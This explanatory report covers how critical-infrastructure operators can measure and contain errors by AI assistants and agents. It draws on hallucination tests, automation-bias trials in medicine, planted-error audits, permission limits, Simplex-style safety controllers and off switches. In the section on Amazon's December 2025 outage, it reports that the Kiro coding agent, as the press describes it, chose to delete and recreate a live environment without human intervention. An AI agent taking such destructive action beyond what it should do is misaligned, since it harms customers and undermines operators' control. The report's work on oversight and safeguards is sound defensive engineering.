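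Markers should grade each error by what would happen if somebody acted on it. The results should list a wrong form number, a wrong part that wastes a van trip and a wrong chlorine dose separately. Leaving out a warning counts as an error even if every sentence in the answer is true. The utility could use another language model for the first round of marking, as many benchmarks do, but such graders sometimes mark confident, made-up answers as right. A person should therefore recheck a sample of the answers marked right and every answer on a dangerous topic.

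The assistant should answer each question several times, in separate sessions. Neubauer and colleagues, who reviewed language models for heating and ventilation, cite one system whose recommendations for operating a building varied from one run to the next. Suppose the invented assistant answers 1,000 questions five times each and gets 100 of the 5,000 answers wrong, an error rate of 2%. The repair depends on how those errors are distributed. The assistant may have failed on the same 20 questions every time, which suggests faulty documents or a fixed gap in what the model can do. Or it may have failed once on each of 100 questions, which suggests that the errors come from randomness in how the model chooses words.

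Finally, the utility should report a range as well as a rate. If the assistant gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong on the first attempt, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were 1.2%, a test of this size would produce 20 or more errors only about one time in 40, and if it were 3.1%, 20 or fewer errors would be just as unlikely. In a month of 10,000 answers, that range means about 120 to 310 wrong ones.

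Repeating the questions narrows that range less than it seems to. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would give about 1.6% to 2.4%, which is too narrow if the same questions fail each time. The range is much wider for small groups of questions. For example, one error in 50 chlorine questions is also 2%, but the range runs from nearly zero to about 11%. The full sample is large enough to estimate the assistant's error rate roughly, but showing that it meets a strict target takes many more trials.

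### What retrieval and citations leave unsolved

Several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that giving the assistant manuals to search reduces errors. The manuals supply facts the model never learned, and a citation lets an operator check the answer in seconds. But when the search finds nothing useful, training that rewards guessing still encourages the model to guess. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong.

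| Fault | At the invented utility | What an operator finds at the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search fetches the manual of a related pump | A real figure for a different model number |
| Outdated revision | The search fetches the 2011 manual, and the 2019 edition lowered the limit | A real page that supports the answer |
| Wrong summary | The answer gives 8 bar and omits "only with the relief valve fitted" | The missing condition, if the operator reads the whole paragraph |
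| Nothing found | The model guesses from what it knows of pumps in general | No page, or a page about something else |

Errors from an outdated revision are the hardest to notice because the assistant has reported the supplied text accurately. Cossio distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer from the 2011 manual is faithful but false, and a test that compares answers only with their cited pages would mark it correct. This is another reason for experts to write the reference answers from the current manuals first.

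A utility can learn more from its test if the markers also record, for each wrong answer, whether the search fetched the right passage. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors came from old revisions of manuals. Deleting those revisions from the search would fix all 12 errors in an afternoon, whereas a better language model would still repeat them. If most errors were wrong summaries, the utility could make the assistant display the original paragraph, though reading it would take up some of the time the assistant saves.

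### Software that detects hallucinations

Researchers are also trying to catch hallucinations automatically. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This should work fairly well on random errors, such as a pressure given as 6 bar in one answer and 8 bar in the next. It can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a wrong value taken from an outdated manual.

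Another approach is to read the model's internal state. At each step of writing, a model produces long lists of numbers, and a small formula called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany a failure. Because a probe can run while the model is still writing, it might stop a bad answer before anyone sees it.

Probes may score well and still not give warning in time. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. They chose it partly because it begins at a definite point in the text. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open models, marked where each loop began, and set the alarms to go off on at most 5% of healthy responses.

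Nearly every detection method scored very well when judged on whole responses. Even a rule that only checked whether the response had reached the maximum length scored almost 1 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That rule can never give a warning, because the loop is over by the time it triggers. In two of the models, most of the probes' first alarms came before the loop, typically by 137 to 232 tokens (fragments of text). In the third model, most came after the loop had started.

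These results don't show how well a probe would detect a hallucinated pressure, which may come with much less warning than a loop, or none. But they do show that a buyer should ask when the alarm comes as well as how often it is right. A late alarm may be good enough for the utility's assistant, because the software can hold back an answer until it is complete, but it would be too late if an agent had already changed a setting.

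The number of false alarms matters too. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the invented assistant's wrong answers and also flags 5% of the right ones. In a month it would raise 160 true alarms and 490 false ones, about three in four of them false, and 40 wrong answers would go unflagged. The utility could still use the detector to decide which answers to check first, but would have to measure the detector's accuracy on the utility's own questions, the same way it measures the assistant's.

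### Speech transcription in hospitals

Hospitals adopted automatic transcription largely to save skilled people from paperwork, which is also why utilities want AI assistants for manuals. The best-known measurement of transcription errors is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, as it was in spring 2023, so their error rates are not a guide to current products.

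Researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings twice, about a month apart. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. The researchers looked for passages where the two transcripts differed and checked those by hand. They found whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and these errors occurred more often in recordings with longer silences.

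About 38% of the inventions contained something harmful, such as violence or a false association. In one, Whisper turned a remark about a boy taking an umbrella into a story about someone who killed several people. The method probably undercounted inventions, because it looked for differences between two runs and would have missed any that Whisper repeated word for word. The recordings were also interviews for language research, not medical appointments, so a hospital could not have taken 1.4% as its own rate even in 2023.

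The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that about 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, and that Nabla deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the only complete record of what was said, so a doctor who reads the note later can check it only against her memory.

Newer systems also write the medical note from the conversation, so they can introduce errors in both transcribing and summarising. Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured the summarising errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians compared 450 notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

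A note in the study had about 29 sentences, so even at a rate of 1.47%, the 84 serious errors amount to roughly one for every five notes. Omissions were more common. The clinicians marked 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%, as omissions from the notes. About 17% of those were serious, so serious omissions outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one. A hospital that counted only false statements would have missed most of the serious errors. The researchers were deliberately comparing different instructions and set-ups, some of them poor, and the better ones made fewer serious errors. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of software, so they had a reason to show that it could improve, but they also published the bad results.

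Evidence from real clinics is stronger on time saved than on errors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to use Nabla's AI scribe, use Microsoft's, or work as usual. Nabla's users spent about 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while Microsoft's users showed no clear saving. The researchers assessed accuracy through a survey, in which doctors said they noticed clinically significant mistakes "occasionally". The study also recorded one case of mild harm to a patient.

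Doctors can report only the mistakes they notice, so the survey can't show how many they missed in the notes they signed. To find out, a hospital could ask a few hundred patients for permission to keep the recordings of their appointments. Clinicians who were not at the appointments could list what each note must contain, and the hospital could then check the notes against the recordings and the lists.

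## Checking whether human review catches the errors

Most organisations that use a language model in essential work say that a person checks its output. Nicholas Buggs, an enterprise architect at the NRC, told a symposium that the people using its AI are "always validating" the output, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. He may well be right, but experts can check every output and still miss errors, and his statement doesn't show how many they find.

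The escaped-error rate is the model's error rate, p, multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss, m:

escaped-error rate = p × m

At the invented utility, p is 2% and m is 20%, which gives the 40 escaped errors a month used so far. Both percentages are assumptions, and a real operator has to measure them.

### How a better model can disappoint

Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model with one that gives 50 wrong answers a month instead of 200. If staff still caught 80% of them, they would miss only 10.

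But staff may check less carefully than they did before. An operator who asks 20 questions a week used to get a wrong answer about every two and a half weeks, and now gets one about every ten weeks. After two months of right answers, it is natural to stop opening the manual. If staff come to miss 60% of the errors, 30 will escape each month. That is still better than the previous 40, but it is a drop of only a quarter, compared with the three quarters that a test of the model alone would have led the utility to expect. If staff missed 80%, 40 would escape each month, as before.

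The danger is greatest if the utility relies on the improvement before checking that it exists. A manager who believes that only 10 errors escape might let the assistant propose pump settings, or cut the time allowed for checking, which would again raise the share of errors that reviewers miss.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A related problem, complacency, is watching an automatic system less closely than the job requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions cure them. A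 utility therefore can't rely on a notice telling operators to check the manual.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

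| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They had good reason to become suspicious, since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, fifteen times the invented assistant's error rate.

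Researchers have since run similar trials with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that recruited doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, and the group with the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

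That result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison group had correct advice. Part of the difference between the groups may come from that help, and the trial can't separate this from harm done by the wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly addresses this problem with a simulation involving 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice, although correct advice helped them a great deal.

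*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial of a way to reduce automation bias. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

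The warnings probably helped, but the interval includes very small effects, and the trial can't show which of the two cues was responsible. The score also measures the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not the share of errors they caught. An operator would need that share to calculate how many errors get past review.

### Skill after months with the tool

People who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it for some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*)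 compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, sets out the objections to the study. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. It isn't clear whether the later patients examined without the software were chosen at random. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination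 before and 0.063 after).

The higher share of men in the later group, 45% against 38%, can't explain the fall in the detection rate. Men in this study were more likely to have an adenoma, so having more of them should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured. But three months at four centres is limited evidence for a general claim about skill.

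A Norwegian trial with a stronger design in some respects found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than counting adenomas. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for patient differences the last rate was about the same as the first.

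The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, and the Polish study's interval starts at a fall of 1.6, so a modest loss would fit both. Of the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors, three performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all had gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software by the time they were measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and his co-authors, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the tool.

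A utility's operators would be in the same position as the participants in the Polish study, using the assistant on most days and having to manage without it during an outage. Even if some weeks of practice could restore any skill they had lost, they would lack it when they needed it most.

In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that lost practice isn't always harmful. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They think this becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for when the tool is missing or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

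Operators at the invented utility need to be able to find a figure in a manual and recognise one that can't be right, both when the assistant is down and when they review its answers. If this skill fades, they will miss a larger share of the assistant's errors even while it is working normally.

### From clinics to control rooms

Comparable trials with power or water operators are hard to find, but the problem is not limited to medicine. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the Polish researchers' reply cites a study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

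Control room operators have some advantages over the doctors in these trials. The doctors had only the text of a written case, whereas an operator can often check the assistant's answer against a gauge or ask a colleague, and may hear a pump running at the wrong pressure. The doctors also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

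In other respects an operator is in a worse position than the doctors to catch errors. The doctors judged six cases in which up to half of the advice was wrong, while an operator might use an assistant for a year, in the middle of other work, and rarely see it fail. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under similar conditions. The medical figures are good grounds for doubting an untested claim that staff catch 80% of errors, but they don't show what percentage staff at a water utility would catch.

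### When a person and an AI do better together

Defenders of human review are right that, in principle, people and machines can do better together than either can alone, because they make different mistakes. Suppose the invented utility's operators get 3% of manual lookups wrong and the assistant gets 2% wrong, independently. If an operator looked up every figure before seeing the assistant's answer, and correctly settled every disagreement, both would be wrong only 0.06% of the time, or six times a month. But the operator would then be doing all the work the assistant was meant to save.

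Colonoscopy is the best real example. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with detection software and 36.7% without. The software draws a box on an image that the doctor is already examining, so checking a false alarm takes only a second look. But a trial at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit (40.1% with the software, 41.8% without), and the Polish researchers suspect that some of the randomised trials overstated the gain because using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it.

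Results with language models have been less encouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, while the model alone scored higher than either group. That model is now old, but the problem was how the doctors used it, which a better model would not fix by itself.

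Research described in Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, helps explain the pattern. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but a human check made results worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One cause is that people also overrule correct advice. This habit, called algorithm aversion, appeared in about three quarters of the studies on it and is strongest among highly trained experts.

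The utility can put this into its calculation. Let c be the share of wrong answers that staff catch, and f the share of right answers that they replace with wrong ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

With the original assistant, staff catch 80% of the 2% of answers that are wrong, so review reduces errors only if f, the share of right answers they wrongly overrule, stays below about 1.6%. With the better model, staff are less careful and catch 40% of the 0.5% that are wrong, so f has to stay below 0.2%. If f were 0.5%, review would prevent 20 errors a month and add about 50.

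The review may still be worth keeping, since catching one wrong chlorine dose may matter more than overruling 50 correct form numbers. But the mistaken overrulings are a reason to focus the staff's effort on questions where they have information the model lacks, such as how the north pump has behaved since its last repair.

### What a reviewer needs

Operators need rostered time to check the AI's answers. Checking 10,000 answers a month at 2 minutes each takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Without those hours, operators will judge answers by whether they sound right, and a language model's wrong answers usually sound right.

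The reviewer also needs quick access to evidence that the assistant did not write. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, so a link that opens the manual at the cited page may do more good than another training course. For live equipment, CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. A vibration sensor is especially useful because errors in an outdated manual don't affect its readings.

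Asking the model to explain its output is a less dependable check. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for a clear account of how the AI reached its output, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. For example, an assistant that has read the figure for the wrong pump can still give a convincing explanation of that figure.

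Workload matters because checking is often hardest when a wrong answer would do the most damage. During a flood, an operator might have three alarms sounding and a crew waiting on the phone. Warnings can add to the load. CISA and its partners caution that false alarms distract operators and may lead to further mistakes. In the 2026 trial, the traffic lights appeared in cases where half of the advice was wrong, so a red light had a good chance of being justified. If only 2% of answers are wrong, most warnings are likely to be false, and operators will learn to click past them.

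Staff also need the authority to refuse an answer. If accepting the assistant's advice takes one click but refusing it takes a form and a call to a supervisor, tired people will accept it. An operator should be able to stop and use the manual without first proving that the assistant is wrong.

Finally, reviewers need regular work without the tool. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise propose that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. If the utility switched off its assistant one working day in ten, it would lose about $6,000 of its $60,000 monthly saving.

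### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A utility can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by using the method from the medical trials. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the 2025 trial in Pakistan, calls for researchers to put deliberate errors into some cases and compare how people perform. The procedure needs extra precautions in a working control room.

1. Write about 100 wrong answers that resemble the assistant's real mistakes, such as a figure from a related pump, a limit from an old manual or an instruction with its warning left out. Absurd errors would make the reviewers look better than they are.
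2. Tell staff that tests will happen during the year, but not when, and promise that nobody will face discipline over the results. Staff who fear punishment will start rejecting everything.
3. Spread the planted errors through ordinary work over three months. This raises the share of wrong answers from 2% to only about 2.3%, so staff are unlikely to become more alert than usual.
4. Have the software reveal each planted error as soon as an operator accepts it, before anyone can act on it. Test errors about chlorine doses and other dangerous subjects in a simulator or a supervised exercise, where a fault in the software could not hurt anyone.
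5. Record how many planted errors staff catch, and how many right answers they wrongly reject. Keep separate counts for dangerous questions, night shifts and new staff.
6. Repeat the test with fresh errors after six months, and set a second test in which staff answer similar questions without the assistant.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend the same split in hospitals, with separate audits for performance with AI and without it. The utility should run the test without the assistant once before installation, to get a baseline for the later results.

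Counting trivial and dangerous errors separately matters for the same reason as it did with nuclear defect reports. Suppose that, of the month's 200 wrong answers, staff catch 153 of the 180 about trivial matters but only 7 of the 20 that could lead to harm. The overall catch rate is still 80%, even though staff miss 13 dangerous errors that month.

If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is about 71% to 87%, which means between 26 and 58 errors escape each month. A second test of the same size would reveal a fall to 60%, but could easily miss a fall to 70%. The utility would need about 290 planted errors in each test to have a good chance of detecting the smaller fall. It could plant them over a longer period, or pool results with other utilities that use the same assistant under similar conditions.

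Planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, so an expert should also look up the answers to 1,000 questions where staff accepted the assistant's answer. If staff really catch 80% of errors, she should find about four. Four is too few for a precise estimate, but if she found 15, either staff were missing a far larger share of errors than the planted ones had suggested, or the assistant was wrong more often than in its last test.

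## Limiting what one wrong output can do

Staff at the hypothetical utility miss 40 wrong answers a month, against a target of one. Better checking might halve that number, but tired people are unlikely to cut it to one. The utility can also design its systems so that most wrong answers do no harm even when somebody believes them. Engineers have long designed systems this way because pumps, relays and people all fail sometimes.

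### Sending data out and keeping commands out

The safest link between an AI system and a control network only carries data out of the control network. CISA and its partners advise operators to push the data out, preferably through a one-way transfer and a staging area that they can audit, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network. At the utility, a computer on the control network could copy pump readings every minute to an office server, where the assistant would read them. Some plants use a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back.

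Because the link is one-way, a made-up command has no electronic route to a pump, and neither does an attacker who takes over the assistant. However, the copied readings may be a minute old. The agencies also warn that a central store of operating data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack. Nor does the link prevent an operator from reading a wrong pressure in the office and then adjusting a valve by hand.

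If an AI system has to change something, the next limit is its permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks, defines each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. The survey also separates drafting a change from applying it. An agent at the utility could fill in a request for a new chlorine dose but have no password for the dosing controller.

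Telling the model not to touch the controller is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the password. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts are not enforceable constraints. The model will probably obey the instruction nearly every time, but without the password it couldn't change the dose at all.

### Amazon's outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage in mid-December 2025 that shows why permissions matter. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system, which was then interrupted for 13 hours. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the system ran on. Jacobs reports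 in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the agent made the changes without human intervention.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live system.

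Both accounts of the December event could be true. If access settings were the cause, a better model would have been the wrong remedy and a test of the agent's accuracy would have missed the problem, because the weakness lay in what the engineer's role allowed. An operator who accepts Amazon's account should check an agent's permissions before comparing models.

The press account also implies that an agent may choose a drastic repair that an experienced engineer would avoid. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change, but a person might make it less often. Nobody has published the rate for either, but suppose an engineer with those permissions would delete a live system in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent would do it in one out of 500. Handing the job to the agent would then make the accident 20 times as likely, even with the same access settings.

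Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is sensible, but it adds another check that relies on people being careful. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it, according to TechTarget. A fixed rule that blocks the deletion of any live system without a second approval would not depend on anyone being alert. The outage stayed within one service in one region, possibly because AWS keeps its regions largely separate.

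### Testing a proposal before an operator sees it

Simple rules can reject some bad proposals, such as a pressure above a pump's limit. Other proposals need a calculation, because nobody can tell whether they are safe just by reading them.

In a hypothetical example, three power lines carry 180 megawatts (MW) to a town, and each can safely carry 100 MW. Lines A and B are identical, while line C has twice their reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. Power divides roughly in inverse proportion to reactance, so A and B carry 72 MW each and C carries 36 MW. An AI system proposes switching off line A for maintenance. The stated reason is that B and C can carry 200 MW between them.

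Before an operator sees the proposal, ordinary software runs a power-flow calculation, which works out the load on each line from the physics of the network. With A off, B would carry two-thirds of the power, or 120 MW, and C would carry 60 MW. Line B would be 20% over its limit, so the software rejects the proposal, even though its explanation sounds reasonable and its addition is correct.

Suppose the AI system then proposes starting a 45 MW generator in the town. The lines would have to bring in only 135 MW, and B would carry 90 of that. But grid operators normally want the network to survive the loss of one more line, and if B failed, C would have to carry all 135 MW, so the software rejects this proposal too. An 80 MW generator would be enough, because either remaining line could carry the other 100 MW alone.

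The order of the steps also matters. If someone switches off line A before the generator starts, line B carries 120 MW in the meantime. Bilal and colleagues describe the same difficulty in computer networks, where reaching a good new configuration without a temporary fault is harder than finding one. The software therefore has to test the grid after every step.

The operator sees only proposals that pass, along with the calculated loads. She still has to check what the calculation leaves out, such as whether a crew is working on the line. The calculation will also be wrong if its model of the grid still shows line B in service after someone disconnected it that morning. CISA and its partners suggest putting AI recommendations through the site's existing process for approving changes, which should already cover work permits and recent alterations.

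This kind of check is strong because electricity behaves the same way whatever the AI system proposes. Many other outputs have no such test. For example, no calculation can show whether a summary of an incident report has left out an important sentence.

### Protection that the AI cannot alter

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, even if operators believe the pump is working normally. Protection like this works only if the AI system can't disable it or change its settings. The utility's automatic chlorine shut-off, for example, should have its own sensor, its own power supply and a limit that no account used by the AI system can edit.

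The safety system should also be simple. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a problem from the complexity that programmers add when they solve it. Stopping a pump when chlorine passes a fixed level is a simple problem, so engineers can test the solution thoroughly if they keep it separate from the software that plans the week's dosing.

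A good safeguard doesn't make an AI system safe if the system is often wrong. The chlorine shut-off, which fails once in 1,000 uses, limits dangerous doses to one in 10,000 years only because the dosing pump goes wrong once in 10 years. Suppose the utility lets an AI system set the dose, and it chooses a dangerous one once a month. The shut-off now has to work 12 times a year, 120 times as often as before. It still fails once in 1,000 uses, so a dangerous dose gets through about once in 83 years.

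### Sha's Simplex architecture

Shutting off a process may do harm, for example if a town needs the water. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) describes another approach, which keeps the process running under a simpler controller. Crenshaw (2008) defines the Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

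The design, described in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, has three parts: a complex controller, a simple controller, and software that checks whether the system is still safe and switches to the simple controller if it isn't. The simple controller is highly reliable, while the complex one performs better but is less reliable. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switching software, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

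At the invented utility, the complex controller could be an AI system that fills a reservoir when electricity is cheap, and the simple one could be a few lines of logic that start the pumps when the water is low and stop them when it is high. The reservoir overflows at 5 metres. With the pumps at full speed, the water rises 2 centimetres a minute. The software checks the level once a minute, and the simple controller needs up to 5 minutes to stop the pumps, so the water could rise another 12 centimetres after the last safe reading. The software must therefore switch over by 4.88 metres. If it waited until 4.95 metres, the reservoir would overflow even if the simple controller worked correctly.

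Finding that switching point is usually the hard part because it requires knowing how the equipment behaves at its worst. The software also protects only what it measures. A check on the reservoir's level won't detect a pressure drop in a nearby street, and a stuck level sensor would give false readings to the AI system and both of its safeguards.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey attempts to apply a similar division to language models. They favour an arrangement in which the model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable millisecond by millisecond. A safety filter checks every output first. They model a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size, but a language model could write 60 bar instead of 6, so the filter has to enforce that limit. Du and Chan present their stability argument as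 a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal proofs the field's central open problem.

The design fits a question-answering assistant less well, because no simple program can give verified answers to arbitrary questions about a manual. The closest equivalent is a search box that opens the manual at the right page for the operator to read.

### Reverting and switching off

An operator also needs to be able to switch to a fallback, the manual or conventional automatic method that takes over when the AI is wrong or unavailable. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for when to switch, and updating existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways the AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They also suggest contracts that let the operator, not only the supplier, disable AI features.

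The utility also needs a rule for when the AI system doesn't respond. In Du and Chan's model, if a language model fails to respond, the controller keeps using the last target it received. That is reasonable for a minute, but a pumping target from a busy afternoon could cause trouble if it stayed in force overnight. The utility should give every target an expiry time, after which the simple controller takes over.

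Stopping an AI agent halfway through a job can also be dangerous. If the agent has opened one valve and was about to close another, stopping it may be worse than letting it finish. The off switch therefore has to return the equipment to a known safe state, and it has to work even when the internet connection or the supplier's cloud is down. Gartner, a consultancy that recommends such a switch, has made a widely repeated prediction that a misconfigured AI system could shut down a G20 country's critical infrastructure by 2028, but Express Computer's account of the prediction includes no method for it.

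### Faults that get past several safeguards

The invented utility adds a rule check to its assistant. After an operator accepts an answer, a program looks for pressures, doses and temperatures in it and compares them with a table of limits for the utility's equipment. Many wrong answers contain no number, so catching 95% of the 40 escaped errors a month would be very good. Even at that rate, 2 errors a month would still get through, which is above the target of one.

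The real number of missed errors could be higher. Suppose 4 of the 40 errors come from the 2011 edition of a pump manual, and an engineer used the same edition to fill in the table of limits. All 4 will pass the check because the table contains the same mistakes. The check also misses 5% of the other 36, or 1.8. The total is 5.8 missed errors a month, nearly three times what the utility expected.

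This is a common-cause failure, like the bad fuel that could stop both of a pumping station's generators. Let β be the share of errors that come from the shared fault and c the share of the remaining errors that the check catches. Then

errors left each month = 40 × [β + (1 − β)(1 − c)]

Here β is 10% and c is 95%. Even if c were 100%, 40 × β = 4 errors would remain, so paying for a better check can't get the utility to its target. The utility has to remove the old manual from the assistant's search and correct the table, preferably from the plates on the pumps, which record the limits separately. If that eliminates all 4 errors, the current check would still miss 1.8 of the other 36. It would need to catch a little over 97% of those 36 to meet the target.

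The order of the check and the operators' review also matters. If the check came first, it would remove 190 of the assistant's 200 wrong answers, and operators who still caught 80% of the other 10 would miss 2, as before. But if seeing so few errors made them less careful and they caught only 40%, they would miss 6. Putting the check after the operators avoids this, although they then spend time on errors that software could have removed.

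*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week. Amazon said that only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of them involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting about the incidents. The extent of AI's role is therefore disputed, but even on Amazon's account, a tool that only gave advice contributed to an outage, so keeping an AI system away from the controls was not enough to prevent one.

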